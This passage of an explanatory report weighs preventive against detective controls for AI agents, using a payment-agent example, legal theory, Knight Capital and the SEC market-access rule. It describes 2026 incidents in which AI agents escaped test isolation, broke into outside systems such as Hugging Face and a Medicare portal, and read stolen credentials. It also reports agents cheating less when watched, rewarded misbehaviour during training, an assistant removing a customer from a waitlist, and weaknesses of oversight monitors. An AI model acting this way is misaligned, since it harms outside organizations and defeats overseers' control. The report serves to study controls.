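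*The effects of different types of internal controls on self-control* (Allen, Heninger and colleagues, 2019), a later study involving two of the same researchers, compared preventive controls with detective controls that gave immediate or delayed feedback. Three experiments with 462 participants showed no significant relation between the type of control and self-control, and no effect on ethical judgements. This gives little support to the idea that blocking people weakens their own restraint. But the experiments could have missed a small effect, and people may resent being blocked even if their self-control is unaffected.

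The deployer of an AI agent probably doesn't need to consider morale when deciding whether to block an action in advance. But a blocked agent may try another route to finish its task, so the deployer has to block the other routes as well.

### The choice for one invoice

The remaining reasons are about cost. To compare costs using invented numbers, suppose 0.5 percent of invoices are paid wrongly and each wrong payment loses $2,000. Without any check, the company loses an average of $10 per invoice.

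A later check finds 90 percent of the wrong payments, and the company recovers 95 percent of the money it finds missing. It therefore gets back 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, and loses the other 14.5 percent, which is $1.45 per invoice. A prior check misses 10 percent of wrong payments, so the company loses $1.00 per invoice. In general, checking beforehand is worth

q × L × [(1 − m) − d × r]

more per invoice than checking afterwards, where q is the share of payments that are wrong, L is the loss from each, m is the share the prior check misses, d is the share the later check finds, and r is the share of that money the company recovers. Only r changes in this table:

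| Share of found money recovered | Loss per invoice with a later check | Loss per invoice with a prior check | Most that checking beforehand is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $1.45 | $1.00 | $0.45 |
| 80% | $2.80 | $1.00 | $1.80 |
| 50% | $5.50 | $1.00 | $4.50 |
| None | $10.00 | $1.00 | $9.00 |

The last column is a maximum because it leaves out the delays and false alarms that a prior check causes. It also leaves out any difference in cost between the two checks. If the later check is a nearly free computer comparison and the prior check takes three minutes from a person paid $40 an hour, the prior check costs $2 more. The company should then pay first and check later unless it expects to recover less than about 78 percent of the money it finds missing.

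The prior check also has to be accurate. If it missed 20 percent of wrong payments and recovery stayed at 95 percent, the company would lose $2.00 per invoice with the prior check and $1.45 with the later one. Judgements made in a hurry on incomplete evidence can easily be that much worse than later ones.

An average recovery rate of 95 percent can combine two different groups of payments. For example, 19 out of 20 mistaken payments might go to regular suppliers, who return everything, and one to a fraudster, who returns nothing. If the company can identify the risky group beforehand, it should check those payments before sending them and check the rest afterward. Payments to new suppliers or to recently changed bank accounts are good candidates for advance checks.

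The company can also use both checks. If they miss errors independently, the later check reduces the $1.00 per invoice that gets past the prior check to about $0.15. Adding a prior check to an existing later one therefore cuts the loss per invoice from $1.45 to about $0.15. This saves about $1.30, nearly three times the $0.45 saved by replacing the later check with the prior one.

The calculation is least reliable when errors come in batches. A clerk's error rate might stay near 0.5 percent all year, but an agent with a faulty update could get every payment wrong until somebody stopped it. The loss would depend on how many payments it could make before then.

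### When the law prevents and when it punishes

The economist Steven Shavell studied the same choice in law. In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), he classified methods of enforcement by the kind of sanction, when enforcers intervene, and who the enforcers are. He made the argument again, following the same outline, in a 2003 chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*.

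The law can prevent an act, as when a city fences its reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers. It can also make the person responsible pay after harm occurs. Shavell asks which of these does the most good, net of enforcement costs.

The choice between blocking an act and waiting for harm depends partly on who knows more about the danger. If the authorities can't judge how dangerous an act is, they have a reason to wait, because harm is itself evidence of danger. In Shavell's example, someone leaves a live wire exposed. A court may not know how likely anyone was to step on it, but if somebody does, it can base a sanction on the injury. When the authorities know more than the actor, for instance that an insecticide causes cancer, a ban works better unless they can easily pass on the warning.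 A user who doesn't know about the danger can't respond sensibly to the threat of punishment.

Blocking an act in advance can cost more or less than correcting it afterwards. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than a police patrol, but a police officer in every car would be far too expensive, so the law lets people drive and penalizes bad driving. Acting only after harm occurs also saves money, because most dangerous acts hurt nobody. Shavell guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they dealt with all careless behaviour that could cause an accident.

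Prevention is more useful when sanctions are weak, either because the authorities are unlikely to catch the offender or because the offender has little to lose. Suppose an act brings the actor a benefit of $50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100, which is more than the benefit. If the actor pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters only someone with at least $500, because a 10 percent chance of losing $500 just offsets the $50 benefit. A $100 fine that is certain to follow the act, whether or not harm occurs, deters anyone with at least $50. Neither deters someone with no money, who can be stopped only by a physical barrier such as a fence.

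An AI agent owns nothing, so under this theory the case for prevention is especially strong. The theory also suggests that companies can respond to an attempt before any harm occurs. If the payment system rejects an agent's attempt to pay $40,000, the company can still suspend the agent for trying. Shavell gives a similar example, in which someone who brandishes a gun gives others a reason to prevent the shot.

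Missing information is also a weaker reason to rely on later checks for an agent than for a clerk. A clerk often knows things the company doesn't, such as that a supplier is a cousin. The payment agent works mainly from invoices and records that the company's other software can also read, so the company has less need to wait for harm before judging a payment. But the company can't predict which invoices the agent will misread, so it still needs later checks to catch those errors.

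Shavell calls much of his discussion of actual laws conjectural, and he wrote about governments and citizens. A company controls its payment system more than a state controls its roads, which if anything makes prevention easier. But his observation about safety rules applies quite directly to hard blocks. Regulators require sprinklers, which are clearly valuable and easy to inspect, but they normally don't regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. Similarly, a company can confidently block payments above a set amount, but it can't write an equally reliable rule to block payments that are a bad idea.

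The theory also applies to deployers. Safety rules tend to cover businesses that could do more harm than they could pay for, such as a cinema where a fire could kill the audience. A start-up with $100,000 in the bank and an agent that can move $20 million of its customers' money is in the same position. The threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough, which is an argument for requiring a limit on the agent's transfers in advance.

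### The US government's turn toward prevention

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments wanted to get aid to people and businesses within weeks. Careful checks would have delayed help for honest applicants, so there was a case for paying first and investigating later. But a later check does little good once a fraudster has spent the money, so such payments belong near the bottom row of the table.

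GAO referred to this experience when it revised *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, commonly called the Green Book. In the 2024 draft, GAO explained that events such as pandemics and cyberattacks had shown how hard it is to manage fraud, improper payments, information security and new programs, including emergency assistance. GAO lists prioritizing preventive controls among the main points of emphasis in the final version, which applies from fiscal year 2026.

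The revision also requires agencies to document how they will identify and respond to significant changes, so they can adapt their controls quickly. This matters for prevention because an agency that waits until an emergency to design its eligibility checks will again have to choose between late payments and unchecked ones. Federal law requires the head of GAO to issue these standards and executive agencies to follow them, but it is too early to know whether the revision will reduce the agencies' losses.

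### Limits before the order

Securities regulators have already turned to prevention because automated trading is so fast. By 2010, some US brokers were letting customers' computers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name with no check in between. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this with Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule.

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A daily reconciliation would catch such an error far too late, and even an alert person may be too slow.

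The rule requires a broker's system to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit in total, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or their similarity to earlier ones. With narrow exceptions, the broker itself has to control these checks, so it can't simply rely on a customer's promise to be careful. Three details would be useful to the deployer of a payment agent:

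- The limit counts orders when the broker sends them. One commenter wanted to count only completed trades, but the SEC thought that exposure could build up too quickly for that. It does let brokers discount orders that are unlikely to result in a trade. A payment agent's daily cap should likewise count payments as the agent submits them, or the agent could queue $10 million before the bank executed the first one.
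- A broker may divide a limit among several exchanges, but the parts can't add up to more than the whole. With a limit of $1 million and five exchanges, each can have $200,000, and the broker can't lend one exchange's unused share to another. Five copies of the payment agent could divide a daily cap of $1.5 million in the same way, at $300,000 each.
- The rule leaves some checks until afterwards. Brokers have to receive reports of completed trades immediately, but they can look for fraud and market manipulation later, when there is more to examine.

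Some brokers worried about blocking legitimate orders, since a customer may have good reasons to send two that look the same. The SEC kept the requirement to stop duplicates but asked only for "reasonably designed" checks, which could account for how each customer normally trades.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to a software update. A technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker in the new orders started it.

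The old program was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares, and never retested the program. So when the market opened, the eighth server sent orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions.

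The main problem at Knight was a limit that couldn't block orders, rather than slow detection. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. The orders continued because the limit was not connected to the software that sent them.

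Staff then had to find the fault while the system kept trading. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers started making the same mistake as the eighth. The corrective control made the loss worse because nobody yet understood the cause.

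A hard block on Knight's total exposure could have stopped the orders without anyone understanding the cause, just as a limit on the whole basket would have stopped most of the Citigroup trade. The SEC also thought that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the error. This check would have been far cheaper than a hard block, but it would have worked only against this particular mistake.

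The market-access rule was already in force at the time, and the SEC later fined Knight $12 million in its first case under it. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the order router went wrong. Later that year Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send mistaken orders. A legal duty to block bad orders doesn't ensure that a working block exists, and FINRA still reports brokers whose limits are unreasonable for their business, or who assess each control separately but not their combined effect.

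Knight's loss is relevant to AI agents because it depended on how fast the router acted, not on how it chose its actions. The router was a conventional program, so the case is not evidence of what AI agents tend to do.

### When software makes prior checks cheap

If software can check an invoice in a fraction of a second, much of the case for checking it later seems to disappear. Shavell's fence shows why blocking in advance is attractive, since it costs little and works all night, whatever the intruder wants or fears. Another of his examples, a tollgate at a tunnel entrance, stops oversized trucks before they get stuck. The SEC likewise expected its rule to add little cost for brokers who already managed their risks prudently.

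The argument is right for checks that compare numbers. Once the company has paid for the three-way match, checking one more invoice costs almost nothing, so even a gain of $0.45 is worthwhile. Some delays also matter less with an agent, because it doesn't lose half an hour of work while it waits for an answer.

But software doesn't remove the cost of false alarms. Suppose a prior check mistakenly holds 2 percent of proper invoices, or about 200 a month, and each takes $20 of staff time to clear. The false alarms then cost about $4,000 a month. If the company can recover 95 percent of improper payments, replacing the later check with this one saves at most $4,500 a month, so the false alarms cost nearly as much as the check saves. If the company could recover nothing, the prior check would save up to $90,000 a month, far more than the false alarms cost.

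The company can reduce false alarms by having the software hold only payments that are both suspicious and hard to recover. It can pay a possible duplicate invoice from a supplier of ten years on time and check it against the monthly statement, but it should hold a first payment to a new bank account until someone has confirmed it by phone.

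## How quickly have unauthorized actions by AI agents been found and corrected?

A company that pays invoices before checking them depends on checking them quickly. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, AI developers took from nine days to at least twelve weeks to find out what their agents had done to other organizations.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best known of these. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models gained access to three organizations' systems during security tests. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which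 draws on emails that the Australian government released to parliament.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic and three organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the action | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time | The earliest in April |
| Discovery by the developer | 20 July, after a security alert on 19 July | By 12 August, in a review of past runs | 24 July, in a review of past runs |
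| Detection lag | 9 days from the first intrusion | Up to 54 days | No exact date for the action |
| Affected party told | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July (Anthropic reached two of the three) |
| First correction | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July | The agency took the portal offline on 15 September | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July |
| What nobody could undo | Agents had copied private data and code | The agent had read non-public data | Agents had taken login details, and harmful software had run on 15 outside systems |

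Anthropic says only that its earliest incident happened in April. Counting from April 30, Anthropic took at least 85 days to find it.

### Early alerts at OpenAI

The lag for the break-in itself was nine days, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the evaluation. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected server offline and rebuilt it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

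The detective control therefore worked two weeks before the break-in, but the response failed. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to each other, and concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. A halt on 27 June that lasted until OpenAI understood what the agents were doing would probably have prevented the intrusion.

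Responders were also slow compared with the agents after the next alert, which arrived at 12:03 on 19 July. They began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys in OpenAI's own cloud systems.

Late detection does further harm when a model is still in training. OpenAI found that some unauthorized behaviour during training had earned the model rewards, which made it more likely to happen again. A clerk's misconduct loses the company money for as long as it goes unnoticed, but undetected misconduct by a model in training may also strengthen its tendency to misbehave.

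### Eighty-eight days for the Medicare portal

Most of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI knew about the breach, but more than a third came afterwards:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the agent's action to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time someone at the agency read it | About a day and a half |
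| From then until the agency took the portal offline | About 4 days |

OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 a.m. to an address where members of the public report security problems. The agency's staff found it the following afternoon during a routine check of the inbox, then spent several days confirming the weakness. They found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

The detection lag here depends on who could respond. OpenAI could restrict its agents as soon as it knew, but only Services Australia could repair the portal. For that repair, the lag was 84 days, from the breach until someone opened the email.

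Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The company now notifies affected parties even when it has only partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said real-time monitoring had since allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but it is only one case, and the figure comes from OpenAI.

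### Failed limits and missing limits

At the time of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had a preventive control, an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got out. Anthropic also intended to isolate its agents, but that isolation was never in place. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, the machines had a working internet connection, although the agents had been told they had none.

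These failures call for different fixes. OpenAI needed stronger barriers, and more than one, so that an agent that got past the first would meet another. Anthropic needed someone to try the connection before the first test, which would have taken minutes. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. A deployer could make the same mistake with a payment limit by assuming that the bank enforces the $10,000 cap when the bank was never told to.

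Without a working limit, the outcome depended on each model's judgement. Anthropic's oldest model in these tests recognized that the target was real in all four of its runs, and continued. The newest broke into a real system and stopped once it concluded that the system was real. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison of its models.

Both companies had also switched off some preventive controls, running the models without the safeguards in their public products so that they could measure everything the models could do. OpenAI's tests after the break-in suggest that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and Anthropic says that its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both claims concern cases the companies already knew about, so they are weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new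 ones. The agent in the Medicare case also ran without the usual safeguards, but the barrier it got past belonged to Services Australia.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face was the only affected organization in the table known to have noticed an intrusion on its own. It published a notice on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted well before OpenAI noticed. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

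Much of the later detection followed from the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its older runs for similar behaviour. Neither review was a scheduled control like a monthly reconciliation. If Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in, the other cases might have stayed hidden for longer.

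Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models examine about 50 petabytes of data on around 7,000 specialized processors. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Monitoring the runs as they happened would have cost money too, but it could have limited the damage.

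The public may learn of an incident long after it is discovered. On 4 September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Its leadership had reportedly known for weeks (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

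Later that month OpenAI began reporting incidents under a new voluntary framework, starting with six more cases. It promised to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover such events.

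### Pauses and shutdowns

After OpenAI discovered what had happened, it still had to find everything the agents had left behind and every copy of the model. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family that it had missed earlier. Withdrawing the models therefore took nine days after discovery, and discovery had also taken nine days.

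Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a summary written by an AI system, also lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security and a reorganization. None of these steps could retrieve what the agents had already taken or sent out. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a public software registry's security system removed a harmful package after about an hour, far faster than any detection in the table, but 15 outside systems had already run it.

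Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If on-call staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That alert alone might not have helped, since an alert two weeks before the break-in did not lead to a halt. The pause rule is arguably the more important change, because staff now need a reason to let the activity continue.

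An hour may still be too long for an agent as fast as the payment agent, so its deployer would need the daily cap even with this kind of monitoring.

### Published monitoring figures

The incidents are failures that became public. Routine monitoring should give a better idea of how often agents misbehave, but developers have published few figures. The most detailed are OpenAI's from March 2026 on the programming agents its own staff use, as reported by the trade publication IT Brief Australia:

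| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|
| Runs monitored | Tens of millions over five months |
| Share of activity not monitored | Less than 0.1% |
| Time to review | Within 30 minutes |
| Alerts of moderate severity | About 1,000, many from people deliberately testing the system |
| Alerts of the highest severity | None |

This is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. But the figures count alerts, and don't include a total for confirmed problems. AiNews also reports that the most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting around restrictions, each affected less than 1 percent of traffic. With tens of millions of runs, that could still be more than 100,000 cases.

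A low alert count can mean that agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. Suppose a monitor correctly flags five bad payments among the 10,000 that the payment agent makes in a month. If the monitor catches 90 percent of bad payments, there were about six, worth roughly $11,000, but if it catches only 5 percent, there were about 100, worth $200,000.

To tell these apart, the company has to measure the catch rate separately. It could send 40 deliberately wrong invoices through a test copy of the system and count how many the monitor flags. This test may overstate the catch rate, because real errors include kinds that nobody thought to test. OpenAI compared its monitor's flags with the cases that employees had reported on their own. The monitor had flagged all of those cases, along with others that employees had missed. This is encouraging, but employees mostly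 report what is easy to notice.

The 0.1 percent figure also understates the gap in coverage. It applied to internal programming work, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring there rather than on research runs such as the July evaluation. A company could similarly report 99.9 percent coverage by counting only its payment agent's activity, even if it didn't monitor its purchasing agent at all.

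Alert counts may also fall because monitors get worse at detecting misbehaviour in newer models. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to Fortune, OpenAI's evaluations of Astra, a more recent model, found that this reasoning can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour. If the monitors raised half as many alerts, OpenAI could not conclude that the agents had improved.

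OpenAI's customer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the company's monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and advises customers to keep their other safeguards. The monitor can stop a conversation, but it works asynchronously, so an action may take effect before the monitor reviews it. A deployer should therefore count it as a fast detective control.

### What is missing from the record

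Three disclosures are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, refers to at least 80 cyber incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. Most of the cases in the suit had not been public before, according to Inc. Russia, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection typically took across all of them.

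Known lags understate the true ones because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered. If an agent broke into a system in June and nobody had found out by December, the lag would already be six months, but the case would not be counted. But the known lags may overstate how long discovery would take today, because the reviews uncovered incidents from a time when nobody was monitoring these runs closely.

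The rate of incidents is even harder to estimate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found unauthorized access in six, or about one in 23,500. Those runs were security tests in which the model's task was to break into something, so the rate is a poor guide to how agents that process invoices would behave. OpenAI's July evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents with a hopeless task were more likely to look for a way around it. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that the tendency to attack outside systems can fall to less than 1 percent of its original level when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public product.

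The long delays may be more relevant to ordinary companies than the rates. OpenAI and Anthropic keep detailed records of what their agents do and employ specialists to read them. A company that rents an agent to pay its invoices may have neither, and may learn of an unauthorized action only when a supplier or customer complains.

Incidents also occur in ordinary use, and agents have reportedly deleted their users' files. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, highlighted the case of an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not put that customer back.

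## How much error does a control system accept, and can agents be held to the same tolerance?

Anthropic found six cases of unauthorized access in 141,006 test runs, a failure rate of about 0.004 percent. Auditors commonly set the tolerable deviation rate, the highest failure rate they accept in a control they rely on, between 5 and 10 percent, which is more than a thousand times as high. That range is reasonable for some of a payment agent's errors but far too high for others.

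### Why controls promise only reasonable assurance

The PCAOB's *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*, an archived auditing standard, explains why no control system can offer more than reasonable assurance. People misjudge things and make simple mistakes. For example, software may list every transaction above a certain amount, but a reviewer who doesn't know what the list is for may not investigate the unusual ones. Collusion and management override can defeat even a well-designed control. A company also shouldn't spend more on a control than it expects to gain from it, although it can rarely measure either amount precisely.

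US law also takes cost into account. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act asks only for as much assurance as prudent people would want when managing their own business. Harold Williams, then chairman of the SEC, said in 1981 that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds", a remark quoted in the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). A single control can therefore fail occasionally and still count as effective under the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control.

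### When an error matters

An error is material if a reasonable person relying on the accounts would probably consider it important. As a rule of thumb, many companies and auditors treated errors below 5 percent as immaterial. In a 1999 bulletin, the SEC staff accepted a percentage as a first step but said that relying on it alone has no basis in the accounting literature or the law. In the bulletin's example, errors overstate a company's net income by 4 percent, and management and the auditor leave them uncorrected because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent.

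A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a breach of a loan agreement, increases managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts mislead investors even if equally overstated expenses leave the profit unchanged. Managers who misstate a small amount on purpose can't assume that it is immaterial, and may be breaking the law. Insignificant errors that systems produce in the normal course of business generally don't violate the law.

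The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not a binding rule, but experts at an SEC committee meeting said it had held up well, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024). One of those experts, however, was Lynn Turner, the bulletin's architect.

Most of a payment agent's misreadings would count as ordinary system errors. An agent that closes a gap in the ledger with an unrelated entry is harder to classify. No manager intended the entry, but it isn't a slip like a misread digit. It seems safer to treat the entry as deliberate, because it hides a discrepancy that somebody needed to see.

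### Grades of control failure

Auditors grade a weakness in controls by the errors it could let through:

| Grade | Meaning | Whom the auditor tells |
|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | The control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or find errors in time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting | Management and the audit committee |
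| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that a material error will get through | Management, the audit committee and, in an adverse opinion, shareholders |

Under the PCAOB's standard, a deficiency's grade does not depend on whether an error has occurred. If the payment agent's login can change suppliers' bank details, the company has a deficiency even if the agent has never changed any. Several lesser deficiencies that affect the same account can together be a material weakness. Another control can lower the grade only if it is precise enough to catch an error that could be material.

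This way of grading works well for agents too, because a deployer that waited for a severe failure before calling a control weak would discover the weakness only after the damage had occurred.

### What 59 clean items prove

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked six large accounting firms how they choose samples for testing controls. The firms generally planned on finding no deviations, which are cases where staff did not apply the control as prescribed. Their answers implied samples of 22 to 59 items, depending on how confident they wanted to be and what deviation rate they could tolerate.

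The arithmetic behind these numbers is short. If a share p of all payments is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen payments are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 59 items, p is 4.95 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample would be a less than one-in-twenty piece of luck. For the payment agent, this still allows up to about 495 faulty payments in a month of 10,000. The last column assumes three minutes per check:

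| Items checked, none faulty | Upper bound on the failure rate | Faulty payments possible per month | Value at $2,000 each | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.95% | 495 | $990,000 | 3 hours |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 | $198,000 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 | $20,000 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $2,000 | 1,500 hours |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate is probably much lower. But a test on so small a sample is easy to pass. An agent that got 1 percent of its payments wrong would have a 55 percent chance of showing no errors in a sample of 59.

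Auditors can accept some deviations from a control partly because they have other evidence. Under the PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, a tolerable rate of 5 percent or less suits an auditor who relies mainly on the sample, and 10 percent or more suits one who also relies on other tests. A deviation also doesn't always mean an error in the accounts, since a payment without a recorded approval may still be correct. But if an auditor tests whether an AI agent paid the right amount to the right supplier, every deviation is a wrong payment, so a 5 percent tolerance is much looser than it would be for missing approvals.

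Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes a sample of about 30,000 payments with no failures, which is three months of the agent's work. To be likely to pass, the agent would have to fail much less often than that, because even at one failure in 43,000 payments it would have only an even chance of getting through the sample without one. Changing the model during the three months would also make the results from before the change useless.

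### Errors that fit a percentage

Percentage tolerances suit errors that are frequent, small, independent and easy to express in money. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 percent of invoices wrong for unrelated reasons, such as a smudged digit or an unusual layout. The company can expect about 50 wrong payments a month, worth $100,000 in total before it recovers anything. In 19 months out of 20, the count would be between about 36 and 64, so the company could budget for the loss and compare it with the cost of more checking. A month with 90 wrong payments would be a sign that something had changed.

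A tolerance set for ordinary errors doesn't suit rare, severe acts. Suppose that once in a million invoices the agent obeys a hidden instruction and gives away a login, which costs the company $20 million. At 120,000 invoices a year, the expected loss is $2.4 million a year, twice the $1.2 million from ordinary errors. The company would need to check three million invoices, or 25 years of work, and find no such act to show by sampling that the rate was no higher.

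The PCAOB tells auditors to individually examine any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as one large enough to exceed the tolerable error by itself. Auditors pick these items by amount, but an agent's deployer could pick them by type of action and review every deletion, every change to a bank account and every message to an outside address.

The arithmetic is also misleading when one fault affects many payments. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes except once in 200 months, when a faulty update sends every payment to the wrong account. Its average is again 50 wrong payments a month, but up to $20 million is lost at once. A random sample from March is valid for March, however the errors arose, but it can't be used to judge an update installed in April. Two companies that rent the same model could also have this failure in the same month.

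Agents that behave differently under test are a problem mainly for trials before deployment. Auditors usually choose their items from completed transactions, so an agent can't take extra care with the ones they will choose. In a trial, the agent may be able to tell that someone is watching, and some models in the programming experiments cheated much less when they were told so. A company should therefore base its tolerance for ordinary errors on live payments where it can. This doesn't work for severe acts, because the company would have to let them happen to count them.

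Finally, harm to outsiders may not appear in a company's accounts. Materiality concerns what matters to investors, and under the PCAOB's archived standard, controls over health and safety rules are ordinarily not relevant to a financial audit. The customer whom an AI assistant removed from a gym's waiting list suffered a loss that would not appear in anyone's books. Even a company's own loss is not a misstatement if the company records it correctly, so an agent could waste a lot of money without making the accounts wrong.

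### Several tolerances instead of one

Emett and colleagues suggest in COSO's 2026 guidance that the definition of a "control failure" may have to change because generative AI is probabilistic. They expect organizations to rely less on a single pass-or-fail measure and to set tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, security and how fast the model changes.

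Setting an error tolerance for agents is a smaller change than it sounds, because auditors already accept controls that sometimes fail. Measuring different kinds of failure separately is useful because an agent can be right about 99.9 percent of invoices and still send bank details to strangers, which would barely affect an overall score.

In one of the guidance's examples, a model that looks for improper expense claims goes back for retraining if either its precision or its recall falls below a set level in any month. Precision is the share of its alerts that are justified, and recall is the share of improper claims that it catches. Either measure alone can mislead, because a model could have perfect recall by flagging every claim, or perfect precision by flagging only one obvious fraud. Before the retrained model goes live, people test it side by side with the old version.

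The suggestion gives no numbers and no rule for an agent that meets five tolerances and misses the sixth. A sensible rule, based on the SEC staff's objection to offsetting errors, would be that good results on one measure never make up for bad results on another. Percentages are also awkward for some of these measures. For example, a 0.1 percent tolerance for data leakage would allow the payment agent ten leaks a month.

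### Estimating failures too rare to sample

AI researchers are looking for ways to measure rare failures without checking tens of thousands of runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts from the remark that "zero is not a rate" and cites a study that found no cases of a certain kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the formula above, this result rules out only rates higher than about 0.11 percent, or 11 payments a month for the payment agent.

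Their method applies to a model whose developer has trained it further to make some failure rarer. It has three steps:

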